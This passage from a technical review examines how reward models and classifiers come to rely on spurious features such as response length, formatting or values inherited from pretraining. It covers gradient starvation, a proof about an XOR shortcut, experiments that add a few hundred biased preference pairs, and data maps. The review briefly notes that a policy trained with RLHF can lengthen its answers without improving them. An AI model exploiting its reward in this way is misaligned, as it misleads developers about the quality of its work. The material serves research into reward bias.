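A small change to the example removes the lasting reliance on length without changing the first training step. Suppose annotators choose the better response in 90% of pairs whatever its length, and the better response happens to be longer in 87.5% of pairs. The chosen response is still longer in 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 80% of pairs, and the initial gradients are again 0.4 for correctness and 0.9 for length. But length now adds no information about the label once correctness is known, so the weights converge to 2.20 for correctness and 0 for length.

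The early over-reliance on length is transient in this version, but in the original version it improves the fit to the data throughout training. A checkpoint from the first few steps would look the same in both cases. To distinguish them, a developer would need to know whether length still predicts the label among pairs with the same difference in quality.

Moya and colleagues identify two ways a reward model can come to rely on spurious features even with unlimited data. In mean spurious bias, chosen responses are longer on average than rejected ones, so length gets weight directly. In correlation leakage, differences in length correlate with differences in quality, so the weight on length is generally nonzero even if chosen responses are not longer on average. In the formula given earlier for the final weight on length, μ_s is the mean bias, and the product subtracted from it is the leakage.

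Mean bias and leakage can push the weight on length in opposite directions. In the original example, the average difference between chosen and rejected responses is 0.8 for correctness and 0.6 for length, and the product of the two differences averages 0.48. With the formula's constant factor of 2, mean bias contributes 1.56 to the weight and leakage contributes −1.00. In the modified version, the product averages 0.75 and the two terms cancel exactly. If chosen responses had the same average length as rejected ones but the product still had a positive average, only the leakage would remain, and the model would learn to penalize length.

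The analysis assumes that margins are close to zero and that the policy is log-linear, meaning its log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt. The example breaks the assumption about margins, which reach 3.58. The formula gets the sign of the length weight right but underestimates its size, giving 0.56 instead of the exact 1.39. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, second-order terms brought the prediction back into line with the learned weights when margins grew.

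Moya and colleagues split the error after deployment into a sampling part, which vanishes with more data, and a part that remains because the statistics of the spurious features have changed. If those statistics stay the same, relying on the spurious features does little harm. But when a reward model is used in RLHF, the policy can change them by making its answers longer without making them better.

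The same pattern appeared in models that the theory does not cover. Moya and colleagues trained a language model with DPO to choose hotels whose true value depended on price, distance and rating. Irrelevant attributes such as lobby size and building age correlated with value during training. The model ranked 92% of pairs correctly while that correlation held, 74% when the researchers removed it and 64% when they reversed it. Adding ties between equally good hotels to the training data reduced the drop in accuracy.

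Neither route explains why models use shortcuts when the core feature predicts every label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that classifiers still rely on a shortcut in this case, even though it adds no information. If correctness predicted every label in the two-feature model, the weights would grow without limit, and their direction would very slowly approach that of the classifier that maximizes the smallest margin, which ignores length. Once the core contribution is large, the gradients on the length weight from aligned and conflict pairs balance at a length contribution of ½ ln 4 ≈ 0.69. The length contribution then stays there while the core contribution grows roughly as the logarithm of time.

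With limited data, reliance on the shortcut may not fade even in relative terms. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs. One input was a perfect core feature, one was a shortcut ten times as large that matched the label 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. After 50,000 epochs the classifier fitted every training example, but it got fewer than 40% of examples right on test data where the shortcut was usually wrong. It had used the shortcut for most training examples and the noise to memorize the exceptions, where the shortcut was wrong, because that solution needs smaller weights than one based on the core feature. The proof requires the number of inputs to exceed the number of exceptions by a logarithmic factor, so this cause applies only to finite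 datasets, unlike the two that Moya and colleagues describe. A reward head with thousands of inputs and few conflict pairs could plausibly meet this condition.

### When the time of a correction can matter

The loss in the two-feature example is convex and has a single minimum. Gradient descent reaches it from any starting point if training runs long enough and the learning rate is small. A temporary correction therefore has no effect on the final model, no matter when a developer applies it. A permanent correction changes the final model even if it starts late, as long as enough training follows.

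The timing of a correction matters when training is short. Suppose a developer holds the weight on length at zero until time 4. Correctness then contributes 1.03 instead of 0.82, and a model that stops there ranks all pairs by correctness, while an uncorrected model ranks them by length. If training continues without the correction, the length contribution rises to about 1 within two more units of time, and both weights approach their usual limits. Many reward models train for only one or two passes over the data, so short training may be the more common reason that timing matters.

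The other possible reason is depth. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) studies networks with two parallel pathways whose outputs are added together. As in the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, each pathway multiplies several layers of weights, so a pathway with small weights learns slowly. Any split between the pathways fits the data equally well if their contributions have the same sum, so the split a network ends up with depends on its history.

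To test this, the researchers temporarily froze one pathway in a network with four layers per pathway. When they froze it during the first 150 epochs, the other pathway learned every feature and left no error for the frozen one to reduce later. Freezing it from epoch 750 to 900 made almost no difference. The effect of an early freeze increased with depth in numerical solutions of the equations for pathways of 2 to 13 layers. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2022) had earlier reported that shallow networks do not have such critical periods when combining information from several sources.

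These permanent effects are on which pathway carries a feature, and the network's output on the training task can be the same either way. Length and correctness are interchangeable in this sense only on pairs where both favor the same response, so the order in which the model learns them should matter most when pairs where they conflict are rare. Being learned first is also a poor indicator of how useful a feature is. In networks that combine several sensors, the sensor the network learns to use first may be the one that lowers the loss less, according to *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025).

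Nonlinear networks can also settle on their features early. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* proves that if the initial weights are tiny, the hidden units that become important align with a few directions determined by the data, however many units there are. They stay aligned while the weights grow to normal size. These early directions can therefore affect which features the network has available later.

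### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for cases in which frequent features use up the gradient that rarer ones need. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to features of unequal strength and gave it a formal definition. Let k_i be the strength of feature i and z_j* the network's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

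dz_j*/d(k_i²) < 0,

that is, if strengthening one feature weakens the final response to the other.

In a binary classifier trained with cross-entropy loss and weight decay, the stronger of two features provably starves the weaker one. The proof assumes the NTK regime and features that are only slightly coupled, where features are coupled if the same examples contain some of each. Starvation is defined at the end of training, and under these assumptions the loss again has a single minimum. The theorem therefore describes a lasting effect of the data and the weight decay, and it doesn't support correcting a model early rather than late. Without weight decay, the two-feature reward model has no starvation by this definition, since larger length differences leave the final core contribution at 2.20.

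Their experiments with ordinary networks go beyond these assumptions. In one, a network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. When the classes overlapped horizontally, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes. This time the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

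Another experiment used handwritten digits in which color matched the label 80% or 90% of the time during training but only 10% of the time at test. The researchers also flipped a quarter of the labels, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. A standard network reached 23.7% test accuracy, while one trained on gray images reached 73.0%. The data alone could produce much the same result, even without starvation. The best predictor for the training data gives shape a contribution of ln 3 = 1.10 and color a contribution of at least ln 4 = 1.39, so it also follows color whenever the two disagree. This is the two-feature example with 75% core reliability.

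Photographs of celebrities are a better test because hair color is visible in the image, so a network has little need for another cue. The task was to tell blond hair from dark, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training set. A standard ResNet-50 classified 94.6% of test images correctly but only 40.4% of those in its worst group, the blond men. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on large outputs, which they call spectral decoupling. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 83.2%, while the average fell to 91.6%. The penalty used four settings tuned for this task. In the digit experiment, the network still learned color under the same kind of penalty, but it became less confident about color, so that shape could determine its predictions.

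The same argument applies to preference losses. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) considers training on several dimensions of preference at once, with a single sigmoid over their sum. If the model becomes very confident on one easy dimension, the sigmoid saturates and the gradient for all the others goes to zero. To counter this, the paper leaves out dimensions at random during training.

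### How much a shortcut slows the core feature

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) measured the delay in two-layer classifiers with 100 hidden units. The inputs were strings of 1s and −1s. A function of one set of positions determined the label exactly, and a simpler function of another set matched the label with probability p. In many experiments both functions were parities, which multiply the values at the chosen positions and become harder to learn as the number of positions grows. The networks saw fresh examples throughout training, so they could not memorize them.

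The networks took longer to learn the core feature when the spurious one was simpler or more reliable. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one caused a noticeable delay. Reliability made little difference up to a threshold, after which the learning time rose sharply. Still, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at a reliability of p = 0.99. When data were limited, the delay also led to worse final performance.

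Part of the delay follows from the factor σ(−m). Suppose one part of the network has learned the spurious feature as well as possible, so that it contributes ln(p/(1 − p)) to the margin of aligned examples and the negative of that to conflict examples. The factor is then 1 − p for aligned examples and p for conflict examples. Averaged over the data, it is 2p(1 − p), where without a shortcut it would be 0.5. The gradient on the core feature is therefore 4p(1 − p) times what it would otherwise be:

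| How often the spurious feature matches the label | Gradient left for the core feature |
|---|---|
| 60% | 96% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 4% |

At p = 0.8, the two-feature example's initial core gradient of 0.4 would fall to 0.256. Conflict examples would make up only a fifth of the data but supply half of the remaining gradient, so they are especially valuable for learning the core feature.

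In the datasets of Singhal and colleagues, the formula predicts that length reduces the gradient for learning correctness by only 1% to 7%, because length alone is a weak predictor of the preferred response. The effect could be larger if several shortcuts favored the same response, or on a subset of prompts where length nearly always predicts the preferred response.

Qiu and colleagues also found that some hidden units specialized in the spurious feature and mostly stayed that way, while others slowly learned the core one. At p = 0.9, the spurious units remained long after the network had mastered the core feature. At about p = 0.6, which is closer to how reliably length predicts the preferred response in preference data, the network gradually lost the spurious feature as it learned the core one.

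Qiu and colleagues built other tasks from "staircase" functions, in which learning a simple part helps with the next, harder part. In these tasks, the model learned the two features side by side, and its early mistakes no longer reliably identified the conflict examples. This undermines methods such as SPARE that use an early checkpoint to find those examples.

### A proof for the XOR task

Qiu and colleagues had to assume the network was already in a particular state at the start of each stage. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses the whole course of training for one task without that assumption. Each input has d coordinates, all 1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two, so it is 1 when they differ and −1 when they agree, and neither coordinate alone predicts the label. The third coordinate is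 the shortcut, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of examples, called conflict examples. SGD trains both layers of a two-layer network on fresh batches with a logistic loss.

In the first phase, all outputs are near zero and every example has a factor of about 0.5. The weights on the shortcut and the XOR feature both grow geometrically, but the shortcut also gets a constant push that is about √d times larger. The shortcut soon determines the predicted label for almost every input. By then the XOR feature is far behind, although nothing is suppressing it yet.

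Most of the training happens in the second phase. The shortcut has given aligned examples large margins, so their gradients are small. The shortcut's growth slows, but the growth of the XOR weights drops by a factor exponential in the average margin. By the theorem, if the network trains for as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without a shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflict examples as d grows. The theorem does not cover whether the network would learn XOR with further training.

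The proof requires small initial weights, a wide enough network, large batches and, most importantly, a nearly perfect shortcut. The share of conflict examples, λ, must be much smaller than 1/log d, so it must shrink toward zero as the inputs get longer. With a constant λ, the analysis of the first phase still holds, but the suppression in the second phase does not. The shortcut's growth reverses once its margin passes ln((1 − λ)/λ). For λ = 0.2, this limit is ln 4, the same as for length in the two-feature example.

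For constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar rely mainly on simulations with d = 100. When λ was large enough, several hidden units began to learn XOR around step 500, and the network eventually classified aligned and conflict examples perfectly. The shortcut's weights shrank but did not disappear, and separate units represented the two features, as Qiu and colleagues had observed.

LaBonte and Muthukumar also proved a result for a simplified model of a single hidden unit, in which the XOR feature overtakes the shortcut after a time

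ln(√γ / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), where γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

and w₀ is the initial size of the XOR weight. Starting from w₀ = 0.001, this takes about 16 units of time when 20% of examples are conflicts, 84 when 1% are, and 570 when 0.1% are. Rare conflict examples can thus turn a delay into something that looks permanent within any realistic training budget.

Preference data often contains conflict pairs for length, so it falls far outside the theorem's assumptions and is closer to the simulations in which the network did learn the core feature. The theorem also assumes small random initial weights, so the network must learn the XOR feature from scratch, while the shortcut is already available in the input. A pretrained reward model may not have this disadvantage.

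## What a reward model brings from pretraining and how its scores change during training

Most of the networks described so far started from random weights, but a reward model usually starts from a trained language model. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark paper, describes the standard practice as starting from a supervised fine-tuned model, which has also been trained on examples of good answers. Which feature affects a reward model's scores first therefore depends on how easily each feature can be extracted from the starting model's representations, as well as on how simple the feature is.

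In the previous section's two-feature model, length contributed more to the margin at first because differences in length were three times as large as differences in correctness. If they are k times as large, length's first contribution is 0.75k² times that of correctness, so length contributes more only when k exceeds about 1.15. In a real reward model, k depends on the pretrained representation. If that representation separates right answers from wrong ones more strongly than long answers from short ones, a new reward head can learn correctness first, even though it is the more complex property.

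### Predicting which feature a fine-tuned model will use

Even without pretraining, a network's starting representation affects which features it learns to use. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that when several features predict the same label, training mainly strengthens the one that is easiest to decode from the untrained network. Some networks favored an easily decoded feature over a harder one that predicted the label better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) cites these results as evidence that whether a model uses a feature depends on more than how well the feature predicts the label. Pretraining changes which features are easy to decode when fine-tuning begins.

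In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether extractability predicts which feature a fine-tuned language model will use. Their motivating example was BERT, an early language model. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences share all their words. It relied on this overlap even though a simple classifier can read who did what from its representation with over 90% accuracy.

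To measure extractability, they used minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender divides the labels into blocks and, before each block, trains a classifier on the blocks already sent. If pᵢ is the probability that this classifier gives to the correct labels in block i, then

MDL = −Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A feature that a classifier learns accurately from a few examples has a low minimum description length (MDL), which means it is easy to extract. Lovering and colleagues divided the MDL of the spurious feature by that of the core feature, so a ratio above 1 means the core feature is easier to extract.

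The researchers built 20 datasets of English sentences labeled as grammatical or not. In each dataset, a core feature, such as agreement between subject and verb, determined the label. Each dataset also had a spurious feature, such as sentence length or the presence of a certain word. The datasets each began with 2,000 examples that had either both features or neither. The researchers then introduced examples with only the spurious feature, which play the same role as conflict pairs, and recorded the smallest share of these examples at which the fine-tuned model classified almost perfectly.

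The easier the core feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the fewer examples separating the two the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core feature was easier to extract, models used it even if the training data contained no such examples. At the other extreme, a small network trained from scratch on number sequences failed to learn that the first and last numbers had to match, even when many training examples contradicted the shortcut.

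Preference data contain many pairs in which the shorter response is preferred. These conflict pairs make up roughly 37% to 44% of the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, near the top of the range that Lovering and colleagues tested. If a reward model still relies heavily on length, the reason may be that correctness is much harder to extract than length. The labels could also explain this reliance, because annotators make mistakes and sometimes reward length itself, whereas the core feature predicted every label in Lovering and colleagues' grammar datasets.

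T5 needed more counterexamples than the other models. Lovering and colleagues suspected that this was because they had given it a linear classification head, although it had been pretrained to produce text. A reward model goes through a similar change when a reward head replaces the layer that predicts words. The experiments showed only a correlation. To test for causation, Lovering and colleagues suggested training a model on another task to make a feature more extractable, then fine-tuning the model.

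In a later paper, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Cruz, Pona and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively when the prompt contained a core feature and negatively when it did not. A separate sentiment model provided the reward. For one fairly extractable core feature, GPT-2 learned to ignore the spurious feature once 1% of prompts contained it without the core feature. A second core feature required 5%, and the hardest, which involved counting whitespace, required 50%.

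Even when GPT-2 ignored the spurious feature, it did not always use the core one. In most tasks, it still did poorly on test prompts that contained the core feature without the spurious one, a combination absent from training. Cruz and colleagues studied the policy, not the reward model, and left out runs that failed to learn the basic task. Both experiments used models that are tiny by today's standards, and neither trained a network to rank pairs of responses.

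### Llama and Gemma reward models trained on the same data

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows directly that a reward model's scores depend on the language model it was built from. The study used reward models to score single-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" It compared two groups of words from a dictionary validated by psychologists: agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", which concern relationships.

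They first examined ten leading public reward models, using 54 versions of the question. Models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and Gemma models ranked communion words higher. For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The ten answers that Gemma models scored highest included an average of five communion words and no agency words. For Llama models, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

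The same contrast appeared in the language models before any reward training. To compare two language models that give an answer the probabilities p and q, Christian and colleagues used the score

½(p + q)(log q − log p).

The logarithms measure how much more likely the second model is than the first to give the answer. The first factor reduces the influence of answers that both models would almost never give. With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations of model sizes, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size.

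The public reward models had different training data, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained one reward model from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and another from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and the same set of about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset. They trained each model for two passes through the data with the Bradley–Terry loss, in batches of 16 pairs. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and used each one to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever.

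Training on identical data narrowed the gap between the Gemma and Llama models on agency and communion words but never closed it. The gap was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the first four, and leveled off about a third of the way through training. The Gemma model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy".

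The order of other tokens kept changing after the gap settled. At step 4,000, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with the final checkpoint was about 0.75 for Llama and 0.85 for Gemma. If we ignore ties, roughly 88% of token pairs for Llama and 93% for Gemma were already in their final order.

The experiment shows little about the start of training, because by the first checkpoint, at step 1,000, each model had already trained on 16,000 pairs, about a fifth of the dataset. If the reward heads started with random weights, as is usual, they had no consistent preference for either group of words at step 0, so the gap grew before that checkpoint. The trajectory also comes from a single question and one run per base model. Training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices and keeps the original weights fixed, so full fine-tuning might remove more of the inherited difference.

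### How much preference data it takes to narrow the gap

To test whether more data would help, Christian and colleagues trained further models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback. The source of the data made little difference, but larger amounts reduced the final gap. Mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 pairs or more.

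This threshold is uncertain because the models with more data also trained for longer. Each model made two passes over its data, which took about 1,600 steps with the smallest set and about 13,000 with the largest. In the Skywork run, the first pass ended at around step 4,800. The gap stopped narrowing before then, while the models were still seeing new pairs, so more data from the same source might not have closed it.

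A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was an exception to the narrowing. It favored communion words even more than the Gemma model did, and its gap with the Llama model did not shrink during training on the Skywork data and, if anything, appeared to grow. The Qwen model still differed from both others after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. Whether preference data narrow an inherited gap may therefore depend on the base model.

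A large gap also remained between Llama and Gemma versions of the Generalizable Reward Model, which had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Training for this model keeps the original word-prediction layer and adds a regularizer that preserves the ability to generate text. The regularizer may also preserve the base model's preferences, so this result doesn't show that a large gap would remain after ordinary training on 630,000 pairs. Christian and colleagues say separating the two effects would take more targeted experiments. They also describe concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues (2026), who followed value trade-offs in language models through RLHF and likewise found that differences between base models were largest at the start and narrowed without disappearing.

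### Whether an inherited preference is spurious

The preference for "Freedom" over "Love" is not clearly spurious in the way that a preference for length is. Length predicts the preferred response in the data, but padding does not improve an answer. The Llama and Gemma models learned from the same labels, so the labels alone cannot explain why their preferences differ, and the question has no correct answer.

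The inherited preference may be more accurately described as a default that the training data largely do not determine. For a linear reward head, the gradient from a preference pair points along the difference between the representations of the two responses. If paired responses never differ in some direction, the head's weight in that direction stays the same. *LEVI* (2024) gives a similar result, which it credits to Xue and colleagues (2023). Suppose a pretrained linear model has a nonzero weight w₁ on a spurious feature x₁, and x₁ is always zero in the fine-tuning data. The gradient on w₁ is then zero, so the model keeps relying on x₁ even though the fine-tuning data contain no spurious correlation.

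Few preference pairs include a question about the greatest thing in the world, so the data may provide only weak evidence about how to rank agency and communion words, which would fit the finding that larger datasets narrow the gap. Weak evidence doesn't explain how a new reward head, which has no inherited weights, acquires the base model's preferences. The preferences must come from the representation, perhaps because the words the base model is likely to give as answers resemble good answers in other ways. Christian and colleagues do not establish the mechanism.

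A developer can test a reward model for length bias by comparing its scores for padded and concise versions of the same answer, but has no equivalent reference for values. Two reward models may favor different values without either being wrong. The difference still matters because a developer who chose a base model for its accuracy may also have changed the values that the reward model favors.

### What one-word answers can show

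Scoring every token in a reward model's vocabulary finds the single-token answer it scores highest, without sampling or using another model to write candidates. The pattern also held across the 54 versions of the question. Christian and colleagues (2025) had earlier used optimization to find high-scoring answers of several tokens and saw similar preferences.

But one-word answers are unlike most of the responses a reward model is trained on, so their scores may partly reflect how the model behaves on unfamiliar input. By the end of training on Skywork, the five highest-scoring tokens included strange ones such as "groot" and ".SUCCESS" for the Llama model and the fragment "ERCHANTABILITY" for the Qwen model.

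The main measure is also a rank, which doesn't show how large a difference in reward is. A word can rise by thousands of places while its score hardly changes. In a response of several hundred words, correctness or tone might easily outweigh a slight preference for themes of freedom. Christian and colleagues suggest that the bias would affect policies, because it appears among the highest-scoring answers, but they did not train policies to test this. Their experiments are strong evidence that the base model affects reward scores, but weaker evidence about how much it would change long answers.

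### Biases learned from the preference data

Reliance on style varies less between base models than these value preferences might suggest, at least with ordinary preference data. Wang and colleagues trained four reward models on Skywork data before applying any correction. Averaged over several runs, their RM-Bench accuracies were:

| Base model | Easy | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
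| Gemma 2 2B | 85.8 | 41.5 | 44.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 | 42.4 | 45.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.7 | 44.3 | 43.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 46.6 | 39.6 |

Across the three Gemma models, the gap between Easy and Hard varied by less than two points, although the largest has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. The Llama model's gap was somewhat smaller. Learning rates also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the base model. Still, all four models learned a strong style bias from the same data. The base model mattered more for the heavily curated Skywork-Reward-V2 models described earlier.

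Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) showed in *From Lists to Emojis* that a small number of preference pairs can produce such a bias. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by GPT-4, and removed every example that contained the format they were studying. They then added pairs in which the two responses were identical except that the chosen one used bold text or a list. After training reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one pass over the data, they tested each model on 200 pairs that differed only in format. An unbiased model would choose the formatted response about half the time.

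| Share of biased pairs added | Bold response wins | List response wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | Not reported | 79.5% |

A share of 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs, and 0.70% is at most about 500. With 200 test pairs, sampling error is around 3.5 points, so the first rise for bold text could be chance, but the jump from 51.0% to 71.5% for lists is much too large to be chance.

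The 500 added pairs are probably enough because nothing else in the data counteracts them. The two responses in each added pair have the same content, so only the format can explain the label. The remaining data contain no formatted responses and therefore no conflict pairs, so every gradient that clearly concerns the format pushes its weight in the same direction. Natural preference data are less one-sided, because annotators sometimes reject the formatted response. The experiment shows how quickly a reward model can learn a bias from consistent evidence, but 500 ordinary pairs are unlikely to have the same effect.

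The more extractable feature does not always produce the stronger bias. With the smallest amount of biased data, the model learned to favor lists more strongly than bold text, but with 0.70% biased data the bold bias was stronger. When Zhang and colleagues added equal numbers of both kinds of pairs, the bold bias tended to dominate, so they used twice as many list pairs as bold pairs to produce similar biases, 83% for bold and 80% for lists.

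The first row of the table may include a bias inherited from pretraining. The reward model chose bold responses 57.5% of the time after training on data without any bold text. Its base model often used bold text in its own answers, so pretraining is a plausible source. But the base model also often used lists, and the reward model had almost no preference for those. Alternatively, bold text may resemble some other property that the remaining data rewarded.

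### The missing curves for length and style

These results describe reward models at the end of training. To see when a shortcut forms, a researcher would need to track the correlation between score and length, or accuracy on RM-Bench Easy and Hard, throughout training. If the model learns to reward length before correctness, Hard accuracy should fall well below 50% early in training and then recover. If it learns both together, Hard accuracy should change more steadily. If pretraining has made correctness easy to extract, there may be no early drop.

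Almost nobody has published a curve of a reward model's scores during training. Wang and colleagues report RM-Bench results for several models, targets and domains, but only from the last evaluation of each run. Zhang and colleagues also report only final win rates, although their results with the smallest dose of biased data suggest that a format preference can form within a few hundred steps. A run over their full dataset has about 560 steps, and at a dose of 0.70% each batch contains about one biased pair.

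Singhal and colleagues recorded the margin of each training pair over several epochs and found that the average margin closely followed length. The chosen response was longer in most pairs that the model confidently ranked correctly, and shorter in most that it confidently ranked incorrectly. But they left out the first epoch to reduce noise and averaged over the others, so the result shows that reliance on length persisted across epochs, but not when it began or whether it had once been stronger.

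The order in which a judge sees two responses is one spurious feature whose influence has been tracked during training. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a generative reward model, which writes a critique of two responses and then scores both. Their training data included each pair in both orders, so position could not predict the label. During reinforcement learning, the share of cases in which the model preferred the first response approached one half, although it fluctuated from batch to batch. Theory predicts this for a cue that the data do not reward. However, response length is rarely so well balanced, and this model was not trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

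Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Christian and colleagues have released the checkpoints from their controlled experiments, so other researchers could run RM-Bench on them and plot Easy and Hard accuracy for several base models. But even the earliest checkpoints might come too late to show a shortcut forming. Those models had seen 16,000 pairs by step 1,000, more than a fifth of the pairs in an entire run by Wang and colleagues, who made only one pass over the same dataset. A new run would need to save checkpoints every few dozen steps at the start.

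## Data maps: tracking each preference pair across training

RM-Bench accuracy is an average over many test pairs, so measuring it even at frequent checkpoints can't reveal which training pairs led a reward model to prefer long answers. A data map records how the model's confidence in each training example's label changes from epoch to epoch. The method comes from text classification. Researchers have since applied it to reward models and used related measurements on language models trained with DPO.

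### Confidence, variability and correctness

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, recorded the probability pₑ that a classifier gave to an example's label at the end of each epoch e. Over E epochs, the example's confidence is the mean,

μ = (1/E) Σ pₑ,

and its variability is the standard deviation,

v = √[(1/E) Σ (pₑ − μ)²].

Correctness is the share of epochs in which the model predicts the label. For a preference pair, pₑ is σ(m) at the end of epoch e, so correctness is the share of epochs that end with a positive margin.

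The map plots variability horizontally and confidence vertically. Easy examples have high confidence and low variability, hard ones have low confidence and low variability, and ambiguous ones have high variability. The regions have no fixed borders. For their experiments, Swayamdipta and colleagues ranked the examples on each measure and took the top third.

Here are three invented preference pairs, followed over five epochs:

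| Pair | Probability of the label after each epoch | Confidence | Variability | Correctness | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .70, .90, .95, .97, .98 | .90 | .10 | 1.0 | Easy |
| B | .30, .70, .40, .80, .55 | .55 | .18 | 0.6 | Ambiguous |
| C | .40, .20, .10, .08, .07 | .17 | .12 | 0 | Hard |

In pair A, the chosen response may be clearly better, or it may just be longer, if the model learned to reward length in the first epoch. Pair B may contain two equally good responses, or a short correct one and a long wrong one that the model has not ranked consistently. Pair C's probability fell even though its own gradient always pushes its margin up, so what the model learned from other pairs must have outweighed that push. The annotator may have mislabeled pair C, and the model learned the correct preference from the other pairs. Or the label may be right, but the chosen response is short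 and the model learned from the other pairs to prefer long ones.

Part of the map's shape follows from arithmetic. A set of probabilities with mean μ can't have a standard deviation above √(μ(1 − μ)), which is .50 at a mean of .50 but only .30 at a mean of .90. Examples near the top and bottom of a map therefore have low variability, however their probabilities change during training.

### The original experiments on text classifiers

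In 2020, Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped four datasets with RoBERTa-large. One was WinoGrande, which has about 40,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences that require common sense. They then trained new classifiers on a third of the examples, chosen in different ways, and tested them on WinoGrande and a similar, independently written test.

| Training examples | WinoGrande accuracy | Accuracy on the independent test |
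|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Hard | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Ambiguous | 78.7% | 87.6% |

The ambiguous third did only 1.6 points better than the whole dataset on the independent test. On a question-answering dataset, training on the ambiguous third raised accuracy on an adversarial test from 81.7% to 83.9%. But training also requires some easy examples. A classifier trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande stayed at chance accuracy, while a random 17% was enough to learn from. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous examples with easy ones allowed the classifier to learn.

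They also tested whether low confidence reveals labeling errors. After they flipped 1% of WinoGrande's labels and retrained, the flipped examples fell to low confidence, and a simple classifier could identify them from confidence alone. The test was favorable because all the flipped examples came from the easy region. When they applied the same classifier to the original data and checked a sample by hand, 67% of the examples it flagged were mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the rest.

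### Data maps of reward models

Singhal and colleagues trained each of their Llama-7B reward models for five epochs and made data maps by plotting the mean and variance of the margin instead of the probability. Most pairs had a mean margin near zero, and their margins changed little during training. The link between margin and length described in the previous section was clearest in the minority of pairs with large margins. Singhal and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble learning from most of the data and might rely too much on a small set of easy pairs in which the longer response wins.

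Small margins don't necessarily mean the model failed, though. A well-calibrated model with the WebGPT model's accuracy of 61.5% would have a typical margin of only 0.47. The confident mistakes are better evidence of a shortcut, because in most of them the model still strongly preferred the longer response after seeing the pair several times.

The maps also leave out the first epoch, when a shortcut is most likely to form. The WebGPT model trained on 18,000 pairs in that epoch. For invented pair A, leaving out the first epoch raises confidence from .90 to .95 and lowers variability from .10 to .03, so the model appears to have predicted the preference correctly from the start. The reward models that Singhal and colleagues used for RLHF trained for only one or two epochs, so their maps mostly cover epochs that those models never reached.

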